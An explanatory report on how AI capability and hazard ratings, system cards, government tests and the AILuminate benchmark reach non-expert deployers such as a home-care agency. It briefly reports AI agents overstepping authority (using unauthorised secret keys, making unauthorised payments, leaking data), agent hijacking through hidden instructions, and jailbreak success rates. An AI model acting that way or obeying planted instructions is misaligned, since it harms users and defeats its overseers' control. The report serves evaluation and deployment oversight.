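# Communicating AI capability and hazard ratings to non-expert deployers

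## What must an organisation know before it deploys an AI system?

An AI rating condenses the results of tests on an AI system into something a buyer can use, such as a grade, a label or a sum of money. A capability rating summarises how well the system performs tasks, and a hazard rating summarises how readily it could cause harm or help someone cause it. The hazard rating does not account for how likely that harm is in a given workplace. Developers and specialist testers run the tests and publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. They write these reports largely for other specialists, and many organisations that buy AI systems employ nobody who can interpret them.

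A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, or offers it to customers, without having built the underlying model. It may be a clinic whose software writes up consultations, a school with a homework tutor, a small firm with a chatbot on its website, or a council office that uses AI to draft letters. The EU's AI Act defines the term slightly differently. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is any person or body using an AI system under its authority for non-personal purposes, while a company that puts a system on the market under its own name is a provider, even if another company supplied the underlying model. A small firm that sells a rebranded chatbot may therefore legally be a provider, but it probably knows no more about the model than the clinic does and needs the same information.

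Until a few years ago, a firm that wanted AI had to pay engineers to build a model, which kept many small firms out. Now it can buy a subscription. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging the Communication Gap* that companies can get access to AI without machine-learning engineers, but that non-experts still struggle to understand how such a service behaves and what the consequences of using it are. The number of organisations in this position is growing fast. According to the International Council for Small Business, the share of small firms using AI across OECD economies rose from 7% in 2023 to 17.5% in 2025, and the share of medium-sized firms from 13.6% to 29.5%. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, reports that most use off-the-shelf products and that skills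 gaps are one of the obstacles they face. The sample is not representative, so it is better evidence of the general pattern than of exact shares.

Public services have adopted AI too. The advocacy group CARE (2026), summarising research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care. It adds that 98% of British family doctors have access to such a tool through one healthcare platform, though they don't necessarily use it.

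### The decisions a rating should serve

A rating is useful to a deployer if it can change a decision, and deployers have at least five decisions to make. To decide whether to adopt a system at all, they need to compare it with their present way of working, which has its own errors, such as the mistakes a social worker makes when typing up notes at the end of a long shift. A test score with no human baseline is little help with this. To choose between systems, deployers need results for both products from the same test under the same conditions.

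The deployer also has to decide which tasks to give the system. An overall grade can mislead badly here, because competence in one task is a poor guide to competence in another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "jagged". In February 2026 it found that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. A buyer therefore can't assume, as one might with a job applicant, that a system with expert knowledge also has basic skills.

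How to supervise a system depends on what kind of mistakes it makes and whether the person checking could spot them. A misspelt name is easy to catch, but an invented symptom in a fluent paragraph is hard to catch unless the checker was in the room with the patient. Somebody must also know when to stop using the system. That requires a limit agreed in advance and a way to find out when the product has changed, since a developer can update a model after the contract is signed.

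### Capability, hazard and risk

People often use "capability" and "hazard" loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI ratings. A bottle of drain cleaner illustrates the difference.

| Term | Meaning | The drain cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves | A laboratory measures what the liquid does to hair, grease and skin |
| Capability | The tasks a system can perform, and how well | It clears a blocked pipe |
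| Hazard | The potential to cause or enable harm | It burns skin and eyes |
| Safeguard | A measure that makes a harmful capability harder to use | A child-resistant cap |
| Exposure | How often use meets the conditions under which the hazard can do harm | How often a small child gets near the open cupboard |
| Risk | The probability and size of harm in a particular use | The chance of a burn in this household, and how bad a burn |

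The standard definition of risk, used by both the AI Act and Bengio and colleagues, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The meaning of "hazard" varies more. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines it as an event or activity that could cause harm, whereas a hazard rating describes a product's potential to cause harm.

The capabilities that make an AI system useful often make it more dangerous too, just as a stronger drain cleaner dissolves hair better but also does more harm to skin. A model that knows a great deal about medicines can explain a prescription better, but it also gives a more usable answer to someone who wants to poison a relative. An assistant that can edit patient records saves more time than one that can only read them, but it can also damage those records. Bengio and colleagues report that advances in scientific capability have increased concern about biological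 weapons. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons.

A more capable system is not always more hazardous, however. It may make fewer basic mistakes, so the hazard from malfunction can fall while the hazard from misuse rises. This is a good reason to rate capability and hazard on separate scales, since a single score would let a gain in usefulness hide a loss in safety from the buyer.

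A hazard rating may differ a lot depending on whether testers examined the bare model or the finished product with its safeguards switched on. These safeguards include filters and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. A deployer needs to know which of the two was tested and whether the version on sale has the same safeguards.

The risk from an AI system depends on exposure as well as hazard, and only the deploying organisation has the facts to assess its exposure. A developer does not know, for example, how many of a clinic's patients will ask about overdoses, so it cannot state the risk in advance. The same assistant, with the same hazard rating, may be a small risk in an accountant's office and a serious one on a hospital ward.

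### Who bears the harm

AI note-takers are spreading through British social work, and their errors can harm the organisation that deploys them, its staff and its clients. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute of false details and gibberish in care records, including, in CARE's account, mistaken warnings that a client was thinking of suicide. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, says that the social worker who signed the record may face professional or legal trouble, and that the errors may affect decisions about the person in care. That person did not choose the software and may never learn that it was used.

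The study draws on interviews with 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, and with senior staff who bought or assessed the tools, so it shows that such errors occur, but not how often. Almost all the social workers also reported real benefits. The more telling finding is that the councils' own evaluations concentrated on efficiency and paid less attention to the effect on people receiving care, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. If even public bodies whose purpose in this field is the welfare of those people mostly measured the hours saved, a private firm under commercial pressure is unlikely to do better unprompted. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that the tools need robust regulation, testing and guidance, because outputs that nobody reviews properly could have serious consequences.

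The preamble to the AI Act, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13* page, acknowledges that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. Some of them have no dealings with the deployer at all, such as a neighbour wrongly accused in a case note or the victim of a fraud that somebody wrote with a company's chatbot. The extreme case is catastrophic risk, a small or unknown probability of harm so large that it falls mostly on people outside the deployment. A deployer bears its own losses, and its customers' losses affect it through complaints, lawsuits and lost business. Harm to a stranger may not affect it at all, so a rating designed purely around what buyers want to know would tend to leave out such harm.

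### Why the better product may go unrewarded

If buyers cannot tell when a developer has spent heavily on making its system safe, safer systems can be driven out of the market. Akerlof (1970) described this process in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Owners learn over time whether their cars are good, but buyers cannot tell, so they offer a price that suits the average car on the market. Owners of good cars find the price too low and keep them. The average quality drops, buyers lower their offers, owners of middling cars withdraw as well, and the cycle continues.

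Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* are willing to sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, and a buyer values such a car at 3/2 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*. This is always less than the price, so nobody trades, even though each car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. In the same model, cars do sell if both sides can see the quality or share the same uncertain estimate of it, so trade fails because one side knows more than the other.

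Akerlof used cars as his example because they are easy to understand, and he did not claim the example was realistic. Judging by adoption figures, the AI market is growing rather than collapsing. A narrower loss is more plausible, in which buyers reward price, speed and fluent prose but do not pay for fewer dangerous answers, because they cannot see how often a system gives them. Akerlof points out that in such a market the returns on good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. A developer with careful safeguards therefore improves the reputation of AI in general but bears the cost alone, and a cheaper rival may sell just as well.

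*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument in a simulated market with bad AI systems. It notes that users often cannot verify a system's quality before or after using it. Suppliers have reason to show favourable results and keep quiet about the others. The comparison with cars is imperfect, because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while an AI developer knows more than its customers but may know as little as they do about the rarest failures. Disclosure cannot help with those failures until somebody has tested for them.

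Akerlof lists several market remedies. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller, brand names give disappointed customers something to avoid next time, and licences certify a level of skill. Lecture notes from MIT pair the lemons principle with its rough inverse, the full disclosure principle. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, good ones will do so, and buyers will infer that those who stay silent have lower-quality products. Erlei and colleagues observe that in practice sellers disclose selectively, obscure bad news or make the product too complicated to judge. A trustworthy rating is an attempt to make quality provable again, as the full disclosure principle requires.

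### Why using a system does not reveal its rare failures

A seller has reason to protect a brand's reputation only if customers notice when the product is bad. Car owners do notice, after a few winters. A deployer can judge an AI system's everyday performance reasonably well by running a trial and watching, but this doesn't work for rare failures, mostly because a trial includes too few uses to reveal them.

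A school might try out an AI tutor in 500 conversations. If the tutor gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations on average, the trial has about a 95% chance of finishing without one. If pupils then have 30,000 conversations over the year, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is also about 95%. Even a well-run trial of 500 conversations is far too small to reliably detect such a rare hazard.

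Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They give each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the probabilities for *n* queries are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, provided the individual probabilities do not shrink towards zero. Their experiments also show that a query a model refuses on most attempts may still draw a harmful answer on a later one, so a manager learns very little from seeing the model refuse a dangerous question once.

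Specialists can forecast rare failures without waiting for them to occur. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query in a small set was to elicit a given behaviour, then extrapolated from the highest probabilities. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their misuse forecasts. That is an impressive statistical result, but a buyer might consider a factor of ten in either direction a wide margin. The method also requires the model's word-by-word probabilities or a great many repeated answers, which no school will collect. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a newer technique that estimates failure rates from conversations resembling real use, but reports that it too has limited power to measure sufficiently rare behaviours.

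Other failures can happen every day and still go unnoticed. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarise both. Summaries by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Newer models have since replaced both, but deployers still face the same difficulty. A social worker reading a summary of one woman's records has no matching summary for a man to compare it with, so she could use Gemma for years without seeing the bias. Rickman found it only by building that comparison. A long period without noticed failures may even make things worse by encouraging automation bias, the habit of relying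 on a system's output without enough scrutiny.

### An invented example: the home-care agency

A hypothetical agency sends carers to older people in their homes. Clients and their relatives start 10,000 conversations a month (all figures in this example are invented), asking when the carer will come or whether to take a tablet before or after food. The manager wants an AI assistant to handle these conversations. She has two products to choose from and no AI specialist on her staff.

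A tester gave Assistants A and B the same hazardous prompts, which are questions designed to elicit harmful advice, such as whether to make up for three missed heart tablets by taking them all at once. Assistant A gave violating answers, which break the tester's safety rules, to 0.4% of the prompts, and Assistant B to 1.8%.

The 0.4% is a share of hazardous test prompts, though the manager could easily mistake it for the share of her clients who will get bad advice. Most of her 10,000 conversations are about visiting times, and she would have to check the agency's own records to learn how many are hazardous. The harm from a violating answer depends on whether the client acts on it and whether a carer steps in first. She also has no figure for how well either assistant does the ordinary work, and B may be better at it.

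## What do developers and testers tell deployers now?

The manager of the home-care agency could start by finding out which model each assistant runs on and looking up its system card. If one runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, she would open the company's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, and find a five-page contents list whose last entry points to page 210. The card is short by recent standards. The one for Fable 5 had 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's author regularly reviews such cards but still skipped parts of that one.

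Anthropic puts catastrophic risks near the front and everyday usefulness at the back:

| Pages | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | Executive summary | The main findings on each subject |
| 11–13 | Introduction | Training, usage policy, who ran the tests |
| 14–44 | Catastrophic risk | Help with weapons, automated AI research |
| 45–58 | Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
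| 59–76 | Harmful requests | Refusals, child safety, mental health, bias |
| 77–89 | Agents | Misuse of systems that act on a computer, and attempts to hijack them |
| 90–138 | Alignment | Deception, ignored instructions, evasion of monitoring |
| 139–165 | Model welfare | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| 166–205 | Capabilities | Coding, science, office work, health care, languages |

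She would first want to know whether she may use the system with clients. The closest answer is on page 12, where Anthropic briefly refers readers to its Usage Policy, a separate document that lists prohibited uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones. She would then have to collect the relevant test results from different parts of the card. Those on conversations about suicide and self-harm start on page 66, those on factual errors on page 122 and those on health care on page 198.

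The executive summary would help her more. It reports that on factual questions the model declines to answer less often than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. For a client asking about heart tablets, the extra correct answers may not be worth the extra errors. The summary could also mislead the manager, because many of its results are for Mythos 5.1, which she can't buy. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, and only vetted organisations can get direct access to it. Anthropic does state which version it tested, so a careful reader can tell the results apart, but the information goes out of date quickly. By November the company had moved on to the model on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

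OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has twelve main sections, none of them about permitted uses. It also contains many numbers that a non-specialist could easily misread. OpenAI built several of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use. The manager can use such a rate to see whether Astra improved on its predecessor, but not to predict how many of her clients' conversations will go wrong. The numbers may also change. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after releasing the card, because it had misconfigured the test.

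OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reduces the card to seven points, but a reader still needs to know what a "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) and a "Pareto improvement" (a gain on one measure with no loss on another) are. Most of the points compare Astra with OpenAI's previous model, and Anthropic's safety summary likewise compares Claude mainly with earlier Claude models. A deployer choosing between the two companies therefore gets very little comparison between their models. Neither company gives its model an overall safety grade like those used in the AILuminate benchmark.

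### What a hazard tier means

The most prominent ratings in these cards are hazard tiers. A developer defines a level of dangerous capability in advance, along with the precautions it will take if a model reaches that level. OpenAI uses two tiers, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a new, highly dangerous threat.

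Anthropic draws a similar line between its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It judges, with some uncertainty, that Fable 5.1's underlying model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In older documents, buyers may also see its AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3, which named packages of safeguards. Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. All these schemes concern very large-scale harm, which OpenAI defines partly by a dollar threshold.

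Placing a model in a tier takes judgment. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the results with thresholds based mostly on experts' scores. Astra passed two thresholds and missed one. On the remaining test it scored 63%, against a threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating what a model knows, and this raised the score to 90%. With three of the four results above their thresholds, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because it could not safely assume a lower tier.

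Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model with this rating, if suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September and released Astra to the public two days later, although most people would expect a shop to stop selling a product with a "critical" hazard.

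The "Critical" rating mostly affected OpenAI itself, since it sets out what the company must do before it may sell the model. OpenAI had already announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release, encrypted stored copies of the model and tightened its controls on internal use. It also extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions.

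OpenAI warns that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review a paused task and continue, but if a company has connected its own software to the model, the task stops. For an agency with a client waiting for a reply, this could matter more than the definition of "Critical".

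The tier can even mislead deployers, because a model in a more alarming tier can do better on the tests closest to what an ordinary office has to worry about. OpenAI rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High for cybersecurity, then tested both models in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and many chances to do damage. With the default rules on when to ask for confirmation, Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data, in 8.0% of tests and Astra in 3.0%. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the High tier, failed to refuse 10.7% of jailbreak prompts about severe violence, against 1.7% for Astra. These tests were deliberately hard, and the jailbreak figures leave out the additional safeguards that customers get.

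The cyber rating matters more to a firm that lets an AI agent act on its own servers, because an agent capable of hacking would already have access to them. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious overreach, which included using a secret key that the user had not authorised. The rate for Sol was 0.135%. A firm with similar work could start from those rates and consider how many tasks it runs and what each agent can access, although OpenAI cautions that outside use may differ.

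### Gaps in the documentation

Anthropic and OpenAI document their models more fully than most developers do. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models. An automated system searched the web for each topic, and three language models then voted on whether the developer had covered it in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

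The gaps were largest on subjects that a clinic or a school would care about. Each of the 50 models could earn up to four points for documenting hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, and together they lost 124 of the 200 possible points. They lost 116 out of 200 on child safety and 148 out of 200 on deception. Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found usage information under 97 different headings, so a buyer can't rely on one search term to find it in every card.

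A high score in this audit means a developer has written about a topic, so a thoroughly documented model may still be unsafe. The scoring is also less precise than the percentages suggest. The paper describes 23 subsections, but its scoring table lists 36.

Outsiders can rarely check test results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the settings or the wording of the prompt. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so a buyer could rarely find a second one to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

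Some of the missing details may exist in documents that nobody has entered into the databases the audit used. The disagreement between testers is harder to dismiss. If two organisations often get noticeably different scores when testing the same model on the same benchmark, a buyer should not give much weight to a gap of two or three points between rival products.

Deployers can also download open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run themselves. This appeals to organisations that want to keep client data on their own computers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, and 75.2% had some safety information. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, the document that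 would answer the manager's question about clients.

Even the safety figure is generous, because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, and one vague sentence about harmful content may contain several. A model's number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance language its card contained. They give the example of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards do not mention it, and most of the models come with a standard licence that allows almost any use. A deployer could read everything attached to the download and never learn that the policy exists. Chae and colleagues doubt that a court would enforce such a policy.

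### Government comparisons

A government tester can publish comparisons of rival models, which sellers tend to avoid. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It wrote up the results partly for adopters, and warned that DeepSeek's weaknesses might put application developers and consumers at risk.

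NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers agent hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent obeys them instead of its user. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

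NIST's announcement gives this ratio without the underlying rates, which a buyer needs. A twelvefold increase could be from 0.5% to 6% or from 8% to 96%. A 6% rate might be tolerable for an agent that only sorts newsletters, but a 96% rate would rule out almost any use. Rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. OpenAI reports that on one outside benchmark, hijackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The rates for a single attempt would be lower.

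For jailbreaks, NIST does give both rates. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is also a ratio of about 12, but a deployer can see from the rates that the technique nearly always worked on DeepSeek's model and usually failed on the American ones. How much this matters depends on the deployer's exposure to malicious users. CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model for both comparisons, which if anything favoured DeepSeek.

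The claim about cost is weaker. NIST states in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Its evidence is that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, across 13 benchmarks. This finding is useful, but it compares only one model from each country, which is too few to support the heading's general claim.

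Seven months later the advantage had mostly reversed. CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it cheaper than the American GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The range is wide because developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. At the time, V4 cost more than GPT-5.4 mini per token read and less per token written. CAISI therefore compared the total cost of tasks that both models solved, which is the right comparison for a buyer. It chose GPT-5.4 mini as the most competitive American model after ruling out those that performed much worse or charged much more per token.

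The V4 evaluation also shows why independent tests are useful. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which was fixed in advance and included unpublished tests, V4 performed like a model released eight months earlier. Results varied widely by task. V4 scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, one point behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44% to Opus's 60% on a test of translating software between programming languages, so a school and a software firm should draw different conclusions. CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreak results for V4, so an adopter can't tell from this evaluation whether DeepSeek has fixed its most serious weakness.

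Politics influences which models CAISI evaluates. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST presented the 2025 results as a contest between American and "adversary" AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the finding that V4 was cheap suggests that CAISI will publish results that don't support that message. But a buyer in Nairobi or Leeds, for whom both American and Chinese AI are foreign, should use the measurements and disregard the models' country of origin. Nobody has asked CAISI to warn adopters about the weaknesses of American products in the same way.

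Some government tests are hardly meant for adopters. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 well below the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. These scores don't show that K3 is a worse product or a safer one. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, but the versions on sale have them switched on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The result matters to anyone who defends a network, but it gives the home-care agency almost no information about how K3 would answer a question about tablets.

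### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to give deployers concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. This is close to what the manager needs, and much closer than a system card.

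Article 13 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027. Under their agreement, Article 13 will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery and medical devices.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. The information must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The minimum contents, set out in Annex XII, include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the licence,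 the types of input and output, and the training data. Test results for hazards and error rates are not on the list. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so the duty is lightest for many of the downloadable models that Chae and colleagues found poorly documented.

Probably neither article would help the home-care agency. A chatbot that answers questions about visiting times is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 13 would not apply even after 2027. Article 53 benefits the company that built the chatbot, which has no general duty to pass the information on. If the manager wants it, she will have to ask for it before she signs the contract.

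## How does a test result become a grade?

Turning a test result into a grade takes a series of decisions, and almost any of them can change which product looks safer. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, is a good example because its developer, MLCommons, has published most of the decisions behind its grades. MLCommons is a non-profit association that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that they wanted a single overall grade so that people without technical training could answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?"

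### From 12,000 prompts to one percentage

AILuminate covers 12 hazards. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Another five are non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and of intellectual property. The last two are sexual content and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections. These do harm only in some settings, so a tester may leave them out.

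Contractors wrote the official test's 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Half imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and half imitate someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so developers cannot train models on them, and offers a separate practice set of the same size.

Human raters would take too long to assess 12,000 answers for every product, so several language models do it instead. The product's score is the percentage of its answers that these models classify as violating. MLCommons trained some of the models on answers that three people had each labelled, using the majority label. It keeps the exact line-up secret because a developer who had the models could use them to filter out every answer they would classify as violating, and so get a perfect score without having a perfectly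 safe product.

The grade depends as much on the definition of a violating answer as on the arithmetic. An answer about medicines passes if it includes a disclaimer, such as advice to ask a doctor, and MLCommons instructs raters not to consider whether the answer is accurate. An assistant could therefore tell a client to take three missed heart tablets at once and still pass because it suggested consulting a pharmacist, while one that gave correct advice without a disclaimer could fail. Raters can check for a disclaimer much more easily than they can check medical facts, but the home-care agency needs to know whether the advice is accurate.

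The test also leaves out bias, conversations longer than one question and answer, and expert attackers. Leaving out expert attackers is a large omission. In a pilot study for MLCommons, the testing organisation PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps by adapting them to the model it was attacking.

### From a percentage to a grade

A rate of 0.4% is hard to interpret without another rate to compare it with, so AILuminate compares most products with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models among those small and open enough for many people to run themselves, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference rate. It then divides the product's rate by the reference rate. The table shows the grade thresholds and the grades the home-care agency's two assistants would get at two invented reference rates.

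| Grade | Rate of violating answers | If the reference is 1.0% | If the reference is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1%, whatever the reference | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Below 0.5 times the reference | 0.1–0.5% (**A, at 0.4%**) | No room left |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 0.5–1.5% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Fair | Above 1.5 times | 1.5–3% (**B, at 1.8%**) | 0.3–0.6% (**A, at 0.4%**) |
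| Poor | Above 3 times | Above 3% | Above 0.6% (**B, at 1.8%**) |

With a reference of 1.0%, Assistant A is rated Very Good and Assistant B is rated Fair. If small open models improve until the reference is 0.2%, A drops to Fair and B to Poor, although neither assistant has changed. A manager who chose A for its grade might think the product had got worse.

Excellent is the only grade with an absolute threshold, 0.1%, while the others are set relative to the reference. The cutoff for Very Good is half the reference, so if the reference fell to 0.2%, the Very Good band would disappear. If it fell further, Excellent would be easier to reach than Very Good. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so MLCommons may eventually have to redraw the scale.

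A relative scale suits a buyer who will buy a chatbot anyway and wants one of the better ones. It can't show whether even the best one is good enough for her clients. An absolute scale can, if someone can justify the threshold. Its grades also keep the same meaning from year to year, but products improve and crowd into the top classes, which is why the EU rescaled its energy label in 2021. For AI, it is probably best to print the product's rate, the reference rate and the date next to the grade, so that anyone can see whether the product or the reference rate has changed.

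The public grades are also too old to help anyone choose between models released in 2026. In June 2026 MLCommons still offered version 1.0 of the safety test, along with a draft of a separate jailbreak test whose results do not name the models. As of September 2025, the English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covered 15 systems, all of them versions from 2024. Four received Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b.

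A model's grade can also differ between languages. Gemma was rated only Good in the French results that MLCommons had published by January 2026, while Mistral Large with output moderation was rated Very Good in French but not in English. The French page also lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA without grades, because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out.

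A grade applies only to the configuration that MLCommons tested. If a company adds its own system prompt (the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave), MLCommons' rules require it to present the resulting system as untested. Almost any assistant sold to a home-care agency would have such instructions, so the underlying model's grade is at best a rough guide to the product.

### How far to trust the percentage

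Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of error: the choice of prompts, variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, and mistakes by the judges. They consider the judges' mistakes the largest. They tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, which causes a high rate of false alarms. They also warn that a product's error band can span several grades.

The reference system faces the same judges, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this substantially reduces the effect on grades. It may help less than one would expect, because false alarms add roughly the same amount to every score. Suppose the judges miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of safe answers (both figures are invented). If a product's true rate is *v*, its measured rate is:

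0.9*v* + 0.01(1 − *v*)

Assistant A's true rate of 0.4% is then measured as 1.36%, B's 1.8% as 2.60%, and the reference's 1.0% as 1.89%. The assistants' ratios to the reference are 0.72 and 1.38, so both are graded Good and the manager sees no difference. Even a perfect assistant would score 1%, ten times the limit for Excellent.

Chance also affects the grade, even if the judges never err. On 12,000 prompts, A's 0.4% rate means 48 violating answers. Another 12,000 prompts of the same kind might easily produce 40 or 55. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29% to 0.51%, so its upper end is just inside Good. Grades for single hazards are much less certain. A product with four violations in 1,000 prompts has an interval from about 0.1% to 1.0%, which covers most of Very Good and half of Good when the reference is 1.0%.

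### A test rate is not an incident rate

If the manager multiplied her 120,000 conversations a year by the test rates, she would expect 480 violating answers from Assistant A and 2,160 from Assistant B. Both figures are far too high because the test rates apply only to hazardous conversations.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 200 is hazardous. That makes 50 a month, or 600 a year:

- Assistant A: 600 × 0.4% = 2.4 violating answers a year
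- Assistant B: 600 × 1.8% = 10.8 violating answers a year

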